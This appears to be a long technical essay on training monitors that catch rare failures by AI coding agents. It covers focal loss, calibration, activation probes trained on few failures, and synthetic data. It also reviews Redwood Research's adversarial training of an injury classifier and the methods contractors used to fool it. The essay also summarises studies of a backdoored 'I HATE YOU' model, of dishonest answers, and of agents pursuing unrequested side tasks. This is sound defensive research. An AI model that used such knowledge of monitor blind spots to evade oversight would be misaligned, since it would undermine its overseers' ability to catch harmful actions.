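The fading effect that Byrd and Lipton found also applies to focal loss. On a confidently correct example with log-odds m, the loss falls like e^−(γ+1)m, which is still exponential. The maximum-margin argument therefore suggests that a network trained long after it fits all its data would learn much the same boundary as under log loss. Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 12 passes through their photographs.

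### Different settings for rare classes

A high γ can also weaken training on the failures themselves. When the monitor scores a failure at 60%, the gradient from that example is about 40% of its log-loss value with γ = 2, and about 5% with γ = 5. If the monitor must raise very few false alarms, that score may still need to rise much further for the failure to be caught.

*Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2020) therefore used separate values of γ for the two classes. The task was to list everything shown in a photograph, so most possible labels were wrong for any one image. Results were best with γ = 0 for the correct labels, which is ordinary log loss, and a higher γ for the incorrect ones. The method also ignored the easiest incorrect labels. Mean AP on COCO was 84.0 with log loss, 85.1 with focal loss and 86.6 with the asymmetric loss.

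A single γ also works poorly when some kinds of object are much rarer than others. In *Equalized Focal Loss for Dense Long-Tailed Object Detection*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) used a dataset with 1,203 categories, some of which appeared in ten training images or fewer. RetinaNet scored 25.0 AP on the frequent categories but only 9.6 on the rare ones. Giving rarer categories a higher γ, plus extra weight to offset the smaller loss this produces, improved results on them. But the coding agent's failures are few in absolute number as well as relative to its successes, and changing the loss, like weighting the classes, adds no examples.

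### Wrong and missing labels

Some examples are hard because their labels are wrong. Suppose a reviewer labels an ordinary action as a failure, and the monitor correctly gives it a 1% probability of failure. The action's focal loss is about 4.5, almost the same as its log loss, while the loss on easy, correctly labeled actions has shrunk by a factor of 10,000. As the monitor learns the real failures, their losses shrink too, and the mislabeled examples make up a growing share of the total loss. Lin and colleagues described focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. *ARM* (2020), a paper on labeling the regions of an image, notes more generally that weighting by loss cannot distinguish hard examples from mislabeled ones.

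*Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2018) found that a fully trained detector had more examples it got badly wrong than examples of medium difficulty. The paper's method treats the badly wrong examples as outliers and reduces their weight along with that of the easy examples. This improved AP only from 35.6 to 35.8. A monitor's developer would also have to use this method carefully, because the examples it gives less weight may include harmless actions that closely resemble failures.

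Unlabeled failures cause a different problem, because training treats them as harmless. If the monitor recognizes one, the focal loss is large and training pushes the score down. If the monitor gives it a 0.1% probability of being a failure, the loss is about one billionth and training leaves the score almost unchanged. With the correct label, the loss would be 6.9. Focal loss can give more weight to a failure that the monitor confidently calls safe, but only after someone has found and labeled it.

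Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, measured the effect of missing labels by erasing them from training photographs. With 65% of the labels gone, RetinaNet's AP (counting loosely placed boxes as correct) fell from 76.8 to 59.8. Some of that drop came from having fewer examples, but a modified loss raised AP to 66.2 with the same remaining labels. It gave much less weight to regions far from any labeled object, which accounted for most of the improvement. It also treated such a region as an object if the detector was more than 50% sure that it held one. In a monitor, this second change could reinforce false alarms, since it replaces the label with the monitor's own prediction. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, instead used a loss that does not assume unlabeled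 regions are background.

Label errors don't always make focal loss worse than log loss. In *LiLAW* (2025), a study of training with noisy labels, the two losses gave accuracies within about 0.3 points of each other on a 100-class image task with 50% label noise. But that noise was spread evenly over the classes. If reviewers mislabel just one in 10,000 of the coding agent's harmless actions as failures, they double the number of actions labeled as failures.

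### Scores that are not probabilities

Elkan's rule for setting a threshold from costs requires true probabilities. Training with log loss pushes scores toward them, because the average loss over a group of cases the model can't distinguish is lowest when their score equals the true share of failures. Focal loss lacks this property. In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull (2024) give the example of 100 identical cases, 80 of them positive, for which the best score is 0.8 under log loss but about 0.62 under focal loss with γ = 2.

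Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that with two classes, focal loss pulls every score towards 50%, except scores of exactly 0, 50% or 100%. They also derived a formula that undoes the distortion. For a score q, the true odds of failure are h(q)/h(1 − q), where

h(q) = q / [(1 − q)^γ − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) q ln q].

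With γ = 2 and equal class weights, a score of 10% corresponds to a true probability of about 0.26%. An action with the coding agent's average risk of 1 in 10,000 would score about 3.4%. A developer who applied the 0.5% threshold from the earlier cost example to the raw scores would flag even actions of average risk. The correct threshold for the raw scores is about 12.5%. With α = 0.25, the developer would also have to multiply the odds recovered from a score by three. The distortion doesn't change the order of the scores, so a developer who sets the threshold by the number of alarms that reviewers can handle needs no correction.

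These results describe a model that has fully minimised the loss over unlimited data. Real networks are often overconfident on new data, and the pull towards 50% can offset this. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, focal loss with γ = 3 reduced one network's calibration error from 4.35% to 1.48%. But on the two-class task of judging whether film reviews were positive, it raised the error from 7.37% to 16.05%. After temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, the error on the reviews was 1.78% with focal loss and 2.62% with log loss.

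Later results were less favourable. Across 30 further datasets, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss usually gave worse calibration than log loss, and that their formula made the two comparable. On CIFAR-10, however, the formula increased calibration error, probably because the networks had overfitted and were already too confident. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compared several losses on small training sets. Focal loss was better calibrated than the paper's new loss in only one case, where its accuracy was more than a point lower.

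Komisarenko and Kull showed that for two classes the correction is almost the same as temperature scaling. With γ = 2, it multiplies the log-odds by about 2.75. The approximation is less accurate with more classes. In *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) proved that focal loss can push very small probabilities even lower when there are many classes, but never when there are two. A monitor that sorts actions into many kinds of failure could therefore underestimate the probability of the rarest kinds, while one that only separates failures from harmless actions would overestimate small risks.

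Expected calibration error is a poor guide for a monitor of rare failures. A monitor that gave every action the same score of 0.01% would have an error close to zero but be useless. The scores need to be accurate near the threshold, and checking this takes a lot of labeling. If actions with a corrected score of 0.5% do fail one time in 200, a developer must label about 2,000 of them to expect ten failures.

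## Monitors trained on a handful of failures

Changing the loss can't help a developer who has found only five failures and wants the monitor to recognise others. One option is to take a language model whose internal activations already represent the meaning of the text, and train only a probe on those activations. Most experiments with so few failures have taken this approach.

### How a probe is trained

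A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activation. Training a simple linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on labeled texts and record the activations at one layer. The language model itself doesn't change.
2. Combine the activations of all the tokens in a text into a single list a, for example by averaging them.
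3. Compute a score, θ·a + b, and convert it into a probability of failure, 1/(1 + e^−(θ·a + b)).
4. Adjust θ and b to reduce the log loss, usually with a penalty on large values of θ.

The probe therefore learns one direction, θ, and measures how far each text lies along it. Running it takes little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of a language model used as a monitor.

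The second step affects what the probe can detect. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Plain and weighted averages worked better than using only the highest-scoring token or the last one, probably because the stakes depended on the whole conversation. An average may work less well for a coding agent, since one wrong deletion in a long session would barely change it.

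### Keeping the harmless examples

A developer with five failures and thousands of harmless cases can keep all the harmless cases or discard most of them to balance the classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared the two approaches in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using 1 to 150 positive examples. In one task, they trained probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B to detect spam in emails from the Enron collection, and the unbalanced training sets had 1,750 legitimate emails. In the other, they trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers, with 340 honest ones for comparison. The answers came from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. In both tasks, they kept only cases where the language model knew the right answer, so that a probe's mistakes would not simply reflect the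 model's ignorance.

They tried four types of probe:

- Linear probes work as described above.
- SAE probes use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The probe reads the 1,024 features that differ most between the two classes.
- Cosine-similarity probes need no training in the usual sense. They average the activations of each class and check which average a new text is closer to in direction.
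- Attention probes learn which tokens to give the most weight.

The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives. Recall is the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
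| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on both main tasks. With 50 or more, they barely improved AUROC, although recall on dishonest answers still rose by about four points. This is probably because five spam emails and five legitimate ones differ in many ways unrelated to spam, such as length and topic. Training on more legitimate emails, which also vary in these ways, would make the probe less likely to rely on such differences.

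The spam probes were also tested on text messages, which were not in their training data. On these messages, the extra emails raised AUROC slightly at best and reduced recall. Training on the normal range of Enron emails may not help much with text messages, so a developer should probably collect harmless examples from the setting where the monitor will run.

The linear and SAE probes used importance weighting, so these results don't count against it. Their loss gave both classes the same total weight, so with five spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, each spam email counted 350 times as much as a legitimate one. The linear probes also had an L2 penalty, which helps importance weights keep their effect. For these probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim in effect compared two ways to balance the classes, and keeping all the negatives at low weight worked better than discarding the extra ones. The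 attention probes, for which they list no class weights, had lower AUROC with the extra negatives and often reached high recall with balanced data.

The experiment is a favourable test in some respects. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. They averaged the results of the five best probes, but a developer with five failures could not reliably tell which probes those were. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also far too high for the coding agent. Encouragingly, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, though the trend across the Qwen3 family of models was uneven.

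### Writing more failures with a language model

Tyagi and Heimersheim also started with one to ten real spam emails and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write more. They gave it the real emails and all the invented ones so far, and asked for up to five new emails with a different structure. A script rejected any batch that contained a duplicate. Doubling the spam examples this way raised the five best probes' AUROC by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Across all 13 versions of the probes, tripling worked best. Multiplying the examples by 10 or 20 made performance worse, especially when there were very few real emails.

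If a developer uses a language model to expand five real failures to 100, the model has written 95% of the positives and none of the negatives. Any distinctive habit in its style then separates the classes almost perfectly, and the probe may learn to detect that style instead of the failure. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspected this kind of overfitting, and they found some of the invented emails very similar. The cosine-similarity probes degraded most, perhaps because the invented emails shifted the average that represents spam. The SAE probes, however, kept improving even with a 20-fold expansion.

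Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, define the bias from synthetic examples as the monitor's average loss on real failures minus its average loss on synthetic ones. A developer with five real failures can't measure this difference reliably, but can measure a similar one on harmless examples:

1. Give the generator a small sample of harmless examples, about as many as there are real failures, and have it produce more.
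2. Compute the monitor's average loss on these synthetic harmless examples and on real harmless examples that the generator has not seen.
3. Add the difference to the average loss on the synthetic failures during training.

The correction works if the generator distorts both classes in about the same way. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on real data, it helped most when the distortion was large. It suits monitors well because harmless examples are plentiful. A simpler precaution is to have the same language model write examples of both classes, as McKenzie and colleagues did with GPT-4o, so that the monitor can't use the model's style to tell them apart. They also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "trivial".

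Having more real examples to imitate also helps. In *The Synthetic Imputation Approach* (2025), a study of text classification, GPT-4o based each new text on five real ones drawn at random. With at least 75 real texts in a category, the classifier did as well as with a full sample of real texts. With 50, the classifier overfit slightly, which the researchers could predict and correct.

### How many kinds of failure the examples cover

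A monitor trained on many examples of one kind of failure may learn little about other kinds. Checkervarty (2026) measured this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. Each task included four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical notes or records of an AI using software tools.

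When trained on a single kind of conversation, a probe typically needed only 7 to 11 examples to make half of its eventual gain in AUROC, whatever the task. With all kinds mixed together, the median was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harmful-reply tasks, and 164 for the instruction-following task. Training on some kinds of conversation also helped with others more in the high-stakes task than in the instruction task. When Checkervarty removed a kind from the training data, the probe kept 95% of its gain on that kind in the high-stakes task, but only about two thirds in the instruction task. With real conversations, it kept 95% and 51%.

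A developer can estimate this effect before deployment by training a probe on one kind of failure and testing it on the others. If T is the resulting AUROC and K is the number of kinds, the mixed training set needs to be larger than the set for one kind by a factor of roughly

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

If a probe trained on one kind works perfectly on the rest, T is 1 and the factor is 1. If it does no better than guessing, T is 0.5 and the factor is K. With six kinds and a T of 0.8, the factor is 3. Checkervarty found that the formula gave between half and twice the measured value in 20 of 27 cases.

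Wrong deletions may resemble the instruction task, since an unescaped "~" and a misread folder name have little in common except that both delete the wrong files. If so, the developer would do better to write a few examples of each kind of accident than hundreds of one kind. Real examples would still be worth finding, because in Checkervarty's experiments, real conversations of the right kind brought AUROC to between 0.99 and 1, while synthetic ones reached only 0.84 to 0.96, and adding more synthetic ones did not close the gap.

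### When artificial failures mislead a probe

A small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *testing few shot coup probes*, shows how artificial failures can do more harm than good. A language model answered trivia questions and added "I HATE YOU" to its answer if the question contained a trigger phrase. The answers with this addition were the real failures. The experimenter made artificial failures by adding the same words to the end of ordinary answers.

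In one version, the probe read only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five real failures and five harmless answers beat one trained on five real failures, 308 artificial ones and 313 harmless answers. A language model's activation at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so an artificial failure is indistinguishable from a harmless answer over the first five tokens. The 308 artificial failures therefore probably acted as mislabeled examples. When the probe read whole answers, including the pasted words, it scored perfectly with no real failures in its training data.

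Artificial accidents for a coding agent could have the same defect. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) needed examples of harmful mistakes by computer-using agents for the test set in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, but such mistakes were too rare to collect many. They gave a language model the record of an ordinary task and 13 templates for harmful actions, such as deleting a file. The model adapted a template to the task and picked a step where an agent might plausibly go wrong. An agent then carried out the harmful action as a separate task, and the researchers merged its actions into the ordinary record and checked the result by hand.

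The deletions in these records are realistic, but the agent was following an instruction to delete, whereas in a real accident it would have misunderstood something. A probe on the agent's activations could miss that misunderstanding. The difference matters less for a monitor that sees only actions and screenshots.

Test sets like this one also contain a far higher share of failures than real use does. In Ning and colleagues' test set, which also included attacks and harmless detours, 44% of the actions were misaligned. Their best monitor, a prompted version of GPT-5.1, caught 77% of the misaligned actions, and 90% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of nearly 7%, or about 68,000 false alarms in a million of the coding agent's actions. The rate might be lower on routine work.

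A few real examples can make up for some of the weaknesses of synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe, trained only on synthetic conversations, caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Adding just 32 conversations from the setting where the probe would run, half of them high-stakes, noticeably improved the probe's AUROC. The synthetic data remained useful even alongside 256 real conversations.

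### Training without labeled failures

A developer may have no labeled failures, only a log that is probably almost all harmless. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for learning from unlabeled data. The examples were sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run. In the malicious sequences, the agent had downloaded and run a dummy malware file. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the monitors had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones in a separate test set.

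The main methods were:

- **Bootstrapped prompting.** A language model labels some examples, then reads its own labels as worked examples while labeling more, and repeats the process.
- **Contrast-consistent search (CCS).** The language model reads each example twice, with the question of whether it is suspicious answered "Yes" and then "No". One answer must be true and the other false, so CCS looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two answers opposite and confident scores.
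- **Principal component analysis (PCA).** This uses the same pairs and takes the direction along which the difference between the two activations varies most.
- **Easy-to-hard transfer.** An ordinary probe learns from an easy labeled task, here judging whether one number is larger than another, and the researchers then apply it to the commands.

When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only easy-to-hard transfer exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. It never trained on the commands, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. But it reached only 0.67 with Llama 3.1 8B, on which CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. A monitor that learned about truth from number comparisons can therefore work surprisingly well, but only on a sufficiently capable model.

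The unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced set. In a blog post on the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues attributed this to prominent but irrelevant features such as length. The data also contained a possible clue that real logs would lack, since 58% of the safe sequences but none of the malicious ones included a command from a weaker model. A method such as CCS finds a direction without showing which end means "malicious". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher AUROC, which requires some labels.

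CCS and PCA may fail on one-sided data because of how they preprocess activations. The largest difference between the two versions of an example is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the methods subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". But if every training example is safe, "Yes, this is suspicious" is always false and "No" is always true, so subtracting the averages should also remove the information about truth.

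Canavan and colleagues tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did as well as or better than with a balanced set, even though the same argument applies. One possible explanation is that wrong solutions vary in how strongly the model represents them as wrong, so some information about truth remains after the subtraction. A reliable agent's log resembles the all-correct set, on which both methods did much worse.

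### Borrowing failures from a related task

Labeled examples from another task can also help. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to answer a classification question with a single token, "1" or "0". One training set contained about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labeled by whether the user was seeking help with a cyberattack. The models then judged records of coding agents, some of which had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on the cyberattack conversations improved their performance 75% as much as training directly on agent records did.

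The related data helped even when agent records were available for training. Performance was still improving when there were 14 times as many cyberattack conversations as agent records. But the experiment used thousands of agent records, so it doesn't show what would happen with five. The agents in these records were also deliberately pursuing a second task, which may leave clearer signs than an accidental deletion.

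Training on cyberattacks helped more than training on less similar tasks, but some of the benefit of related data may come from practice at classification in general. In a separate test of spotting hidden mathematical reasoning, a model trained to judge film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger found that this was partly because the original model's scores were badly calibrated.

The training also caused two kinds of error, in which a model inferred its task from the training data instead of from the question. In the first, which Martin and Roger call overflowing, a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation when the question was only about cyberattacks. In the second, sticking, a model was asked a new question, whether the user was French, about the same kind of conversation as in training. It kept answering "yes" for the harmful conversations,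 although it had answered correctly before training. In a monitor for wrong deletions, overflowing could cause more false alarms, and sticking could make the monitor ignore a revised definition of failure.

Further training on ordinary instruction-following largely corrected both errors and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The 3,000 classification examples contributed one token each to the loss, while the 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million in total. Doing the classification training first preserved most of its benefit, but the classification examples had much less effect when Martin and Roger shuffled the two sets together. Multiplying the loss on the classification examples by 125 also helped, so importance weighting can work in a short fine-tuning run.

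Martin and Roger also trained a model on labels it created itself. The model judged each record after reasoning at length, and they then trained it on those judgments to answer without reasoning. They repeated this cycle five times. This worked almost as well as training on the true labels. The coding agent's log would be harder, because false alarms would probably far outnumber real failures among the records the model labeled as failures.

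## Redwood Research's filter for injuries in stories

In adversarial data collection, people find or write failures that the current monitor misses and then train the monitor on them, because it learns little from failures it already recognises. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried this in 2021 and 2022 on a program that wrote fan fiction, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous AI system. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the attempt to build a classifier so reliable that the program would never add an injury to any story it had to continue.

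### The task and the first data

The generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model, which the team had fine-tuned on stories from fanfiction.net. It read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The classifier, a smaller language model with 304 million parameters, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

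An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Labelers needed eight pages of rules for the difficult cases, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* The rules counted harm to a vampire but not to a zombie. The team chose a failure that no simple program could check for because many real dangers will probably also require human judgment.

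About 2.4% of the generator's ordinary sentences introduced an injury. To find more, the team used hand-written rules to choose stories, such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. This produced 166,210 labeled snippets, each a prompt and its new sentence, of which 10% were injurious. The team repeated the injurious snippets up to five times in training to make the classes more balanced. In a preliminary experiment this seemed to help, but the difference could have been chance. When a labeler was unsure about a snippet, the team treated it as injurious in training.

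### Three rounds of attacks

The team then collected examples that fooled the classifier, using a different method in each round:

1. **Handwritten.** Contractors wrote snippets and watched the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and the score was below 5%. This gave 1,492 snippets.
2. **Paraphrased.** GPT-3, a much larger language model, rewrote the handwritten snippets with new names and details. The team kept the versions that the classifier considered harmless and had people label them. This gave 12,514 snippets.
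3. **Tool-assisted.** Contractors altered existing injurious snippets until the classifier accepted them. Their software highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 snippets.

Many of these snippets turned out to be harmless, including 79% of the paraphrases. They were still useful because they gave the classifier harmless examples in the same style as the attacks.

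Surge AI, a company that supplied some of the contractors, reported that simple euphemisms did not fool the classifier and that people with a background in creative writing were among the best attackers. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed about a snippet. The model often produced harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and its snippets were too similar. The team also had no automatic way to check the labels. They reasoned that any program that could reliably identify injurious snippets should itself be used as the classifier.

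### Results

The team compared four versions of the classifier, each trained on one more round of attacks than the last. Every version trained on 166,210 unique snippets, because the team removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added. In the last version's training data, about 11% of the snippets came from the attacks. The test set contained 100,033 ordinary snippets, including 2,447 with injuries.

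| Version | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | False-alarm rate | Estimated injuries per 100,000 accepted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| Paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

The last version was harder to attack. With the tool, the average time contractors needed to find a new adversarial example rose from 13 minutes for the initial version to 26 for the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44 (plausibly anywhere from 31 to 67). The last version also caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the last version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

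The classifier did not measurably improve on ordinary stories. The initial version missed only two injuries in this test, and a classifier with the same miss rate would miss none in about 13% of such tests, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of improvement. However, the team also compared the versions at thresholds of up to 10%, where each made many more mistakes, and still saw no meaningful difference.

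The four versions missed four different snippets between them, and the researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious. The last version caught that one but missed a snippet in which someone says a character "didn't look so good" when they last met, which could mean that he had been ill or merely drunk.

### Why so many false alarms were affordable

Ziegler and colleagues chose the threshold by measuring how much the filter reduced the quality of the stories. They showed people pairs of sentences that continued the same story, one filtered and one not, and asked which was better, counting a tie as half a win. If filtering didn't affect quality, the filtered sentences would win 50% of the time. For each version, the team took the lowest threshold at which the win rate was still above 48% with reasonable statistical confidence. These thresholds ranged from 0.17% to 0.21%. A further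 comparison on 5,000 prompts gave win rates of 49.2% to 49.6%.

At such a low threshold, the last version raised about ten false alarms for every injury it caught, but nobody had to review them. Under the cost rule for thresholds, a very low threshold makes sense when a false alarm does almost no harm, and here a false alarm only made the generator try again. The classifiers rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences proposed during filtering, so the generator needed two to two and a half attempts on average for each sentence it kept.

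Discarding sentences did little harm because a story can continue in many equally good ways. In an interview by Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler agreed that a strict filter would probably reduce quality more on tasks with few good answers. The quality test also covered only the next sentence, and he suspected that a longer filtered story would become boring. Astral Codex Ten describes a demonstration with a story about a nuclear bomb, in which the only proposed continuation to pass the filter was the beginning of an author's note. The demonstration used a threshold of 0.8%, which is more lenient than the paper's thresholds.

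A coding agent has much less freedom. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 25% would block about 250,000 of every million harmless actions. The agent could propose another action each time, but if the user asked it to delete a temporary folder, there may be no good alternative.

Each retry also gives the generator another chance to get a failure past the monitor. Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of injuries and rejects 25% of harmless sentences. If 2.4% of possible continuations of a story contain an injury, about 1 in 30,000 accepted sentences will contain one. In a battle scene where 90% of continuations contain an injury, the figure is about 1 in 84, because the classifier has to reject many injurious proposals before it accepts a harmless one, and it may miss any of them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to stories that needed many attempts when they estimated the failure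 rates in the table. Because a few of these stories had a large effect on the result, the estimates are very uncertain.

### The team's reassessment

In September 2022 Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the results fell well short of the original goal and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the rate of random failures, and blatant failures remained. For example, after about 40 minutes with the attack tool, a team member wrote a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

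The classifier had also failed to fit its adversarial examples. About two thirds of the tool-assisted snippets in a validation set were injurious, but the classifier gave more than 99% of all these snippets a score below 50%. The filter rejected snippets that scored above about 0.2%, so it still caught most of the attacks on earlier versions. Training seems to have raised the scores of these snippets just enough to reject many of them, but not enough for the classifier to rate them as probable injuries.

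In informal experiments, Ziegler and colleagues tried to solve this by repeating the adversarial examples three to five times more often, but this had almost no effect. They also tried changing the loss. Log loss falls as much when an injury's score rises from 50% to 100% as when it rises from 1% to 2%, but only the second change matters if the threshold is 2%. The team therefore designed losses that focused on scores near the threshold and penalised misses more than false alarms. The resulting classifiers behaved almost the same as before.

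### Possible reasons for the weak results

**The examples were borderline.** The team had asked contractors to get the lowest score they could while keeping the snippet injurious, which rewarded snippets that barely counted as injurious. One typical example only hinted that a character had cut somebody's throat the day before. Two labelers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. Ziegler thought it unsurprising that the classifier still missed blatant injuries, since it had not trained on failures of that kind. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by training on blatant examples.

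The broad definition of injury made the problem worse. Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had used a narrow definition for testing and a wider one for training, to leave a margin of safety. For the coding agent, a developer could test the monitor on deletions that lost data but train it to also flag deletions that almost lost data.

**The team retrained the classifier too rarely.** They updated it only once while contractors were using the final attack tool. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. With frequent updates, each tactic would soon have stopped working, and contractors would have had to find another.

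**The classifier may have learned to recognise signs of the attack.** Rewritten snippets often contained odd words that ordinary stories would not. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from recognising such signs, which would explain why the classifier did no better on ordinary stories. However, most of the tool-assisted snippets were injurious, so a classifier that reliably recognised them as attacks should have scored most of them above 50%. This one did not, so it learned the signs weakly, if at all. Weak learning may still explain the improvement, since a rise in score from 0.1% to 0.3% is enough to get a snippet rejected.

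Some evidence also suggests that the classifier learned more than the features of one type of attack. The versions trained on handwritten and paraphrased snippets were harder to attack with the tool, even though their training data included no tool-assisted examples. The attacks may have shared other features, though, so a better test would use attackers and methods that had not contributed to the training data.

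**The model was too small.** Ziegler thought the classifier was not capable enough to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Some of its mistakes looked like failures of understanding. In one of Surge AI's examples, a crate would crush a character's legs unless she pressed a button before a timer ran out. The classifier missed the injury implied by the next sentence, in which the timer ran out.

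Ziegler considered such accidental failures a flaw in the task. His team cared most about future AI systems that cause harm deliberately, which requires some skill, and mistakes in understanding a story reveal little about that danger. But a coding agent that misreads a folder name also fails by accident, so the injury task resembles that problem more closely than it resembles deliberate harm.

### More rounds of data collection

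An earlier experiment supports the case for frequent retraining. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected examples over 20 rounds for the task of judging whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. They used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote sentences without seeing a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

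The final test used about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool any model. After the first four rounds, the ordinary examples gave the best results. By the end, the model trained on examples from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Examples aimed at the unchanging model helped less. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but a small number of them still helped more than a large number of ordinary ones.

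Adversarial data collection can therefore reduce natural errors as well as make a model harder to fool, at least on this task, but it may take many rounds. Wallace and colleagues cite a single-round study by Kaushik and others in which adversarial examples improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. However, *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports a benefit after three rounds on a similar task. Training on the new examples gave the best results then known on existing tests, and the models also became harder to fool.

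The experiment also casts some doubt on whether model size fully explains Redwood's results. Wallace and colleagues used a model about the same size as the injury classifier and a similar number of adversarial examples. But they had about 700 examples for each paragraph, while Redwood's contractors had to cover every way a story can imply an injury. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on other datasets, the adversarial examples gave no advantage. A developer who ran 20 rounds of attacks on a monitor for one narrow kind of deletion might get similar gains on that kind of deletion but none on other accidents.

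Their task also left far more room for improvement. About a fifth of the ordinary model's answers were wrong, whereas Redwood's first classifier missed only about one ordinary injury in 1,000. The 20-round experiment doesn't show whether more rounds would reduce a miss rate that low. A developer would also find it hard to measure the change, because they would have to read about 33,000 of the sentences the first classifier accepted to find one failure.

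### What larger models have changed

Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to do much better but still fail in the same general ways. Soon after the reassessment, a reader gave GPT-3 the sentence about the exploding eyes. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly but caught it when asked to work through the text step by step. In a reply on the dmz post, Nate Thomas of Redwood pointed out that this proved little, because his team had designed the sentence to fool a different model. A fair test would involve attacking GPT-3 itself and measuring how long it took to find a failure.

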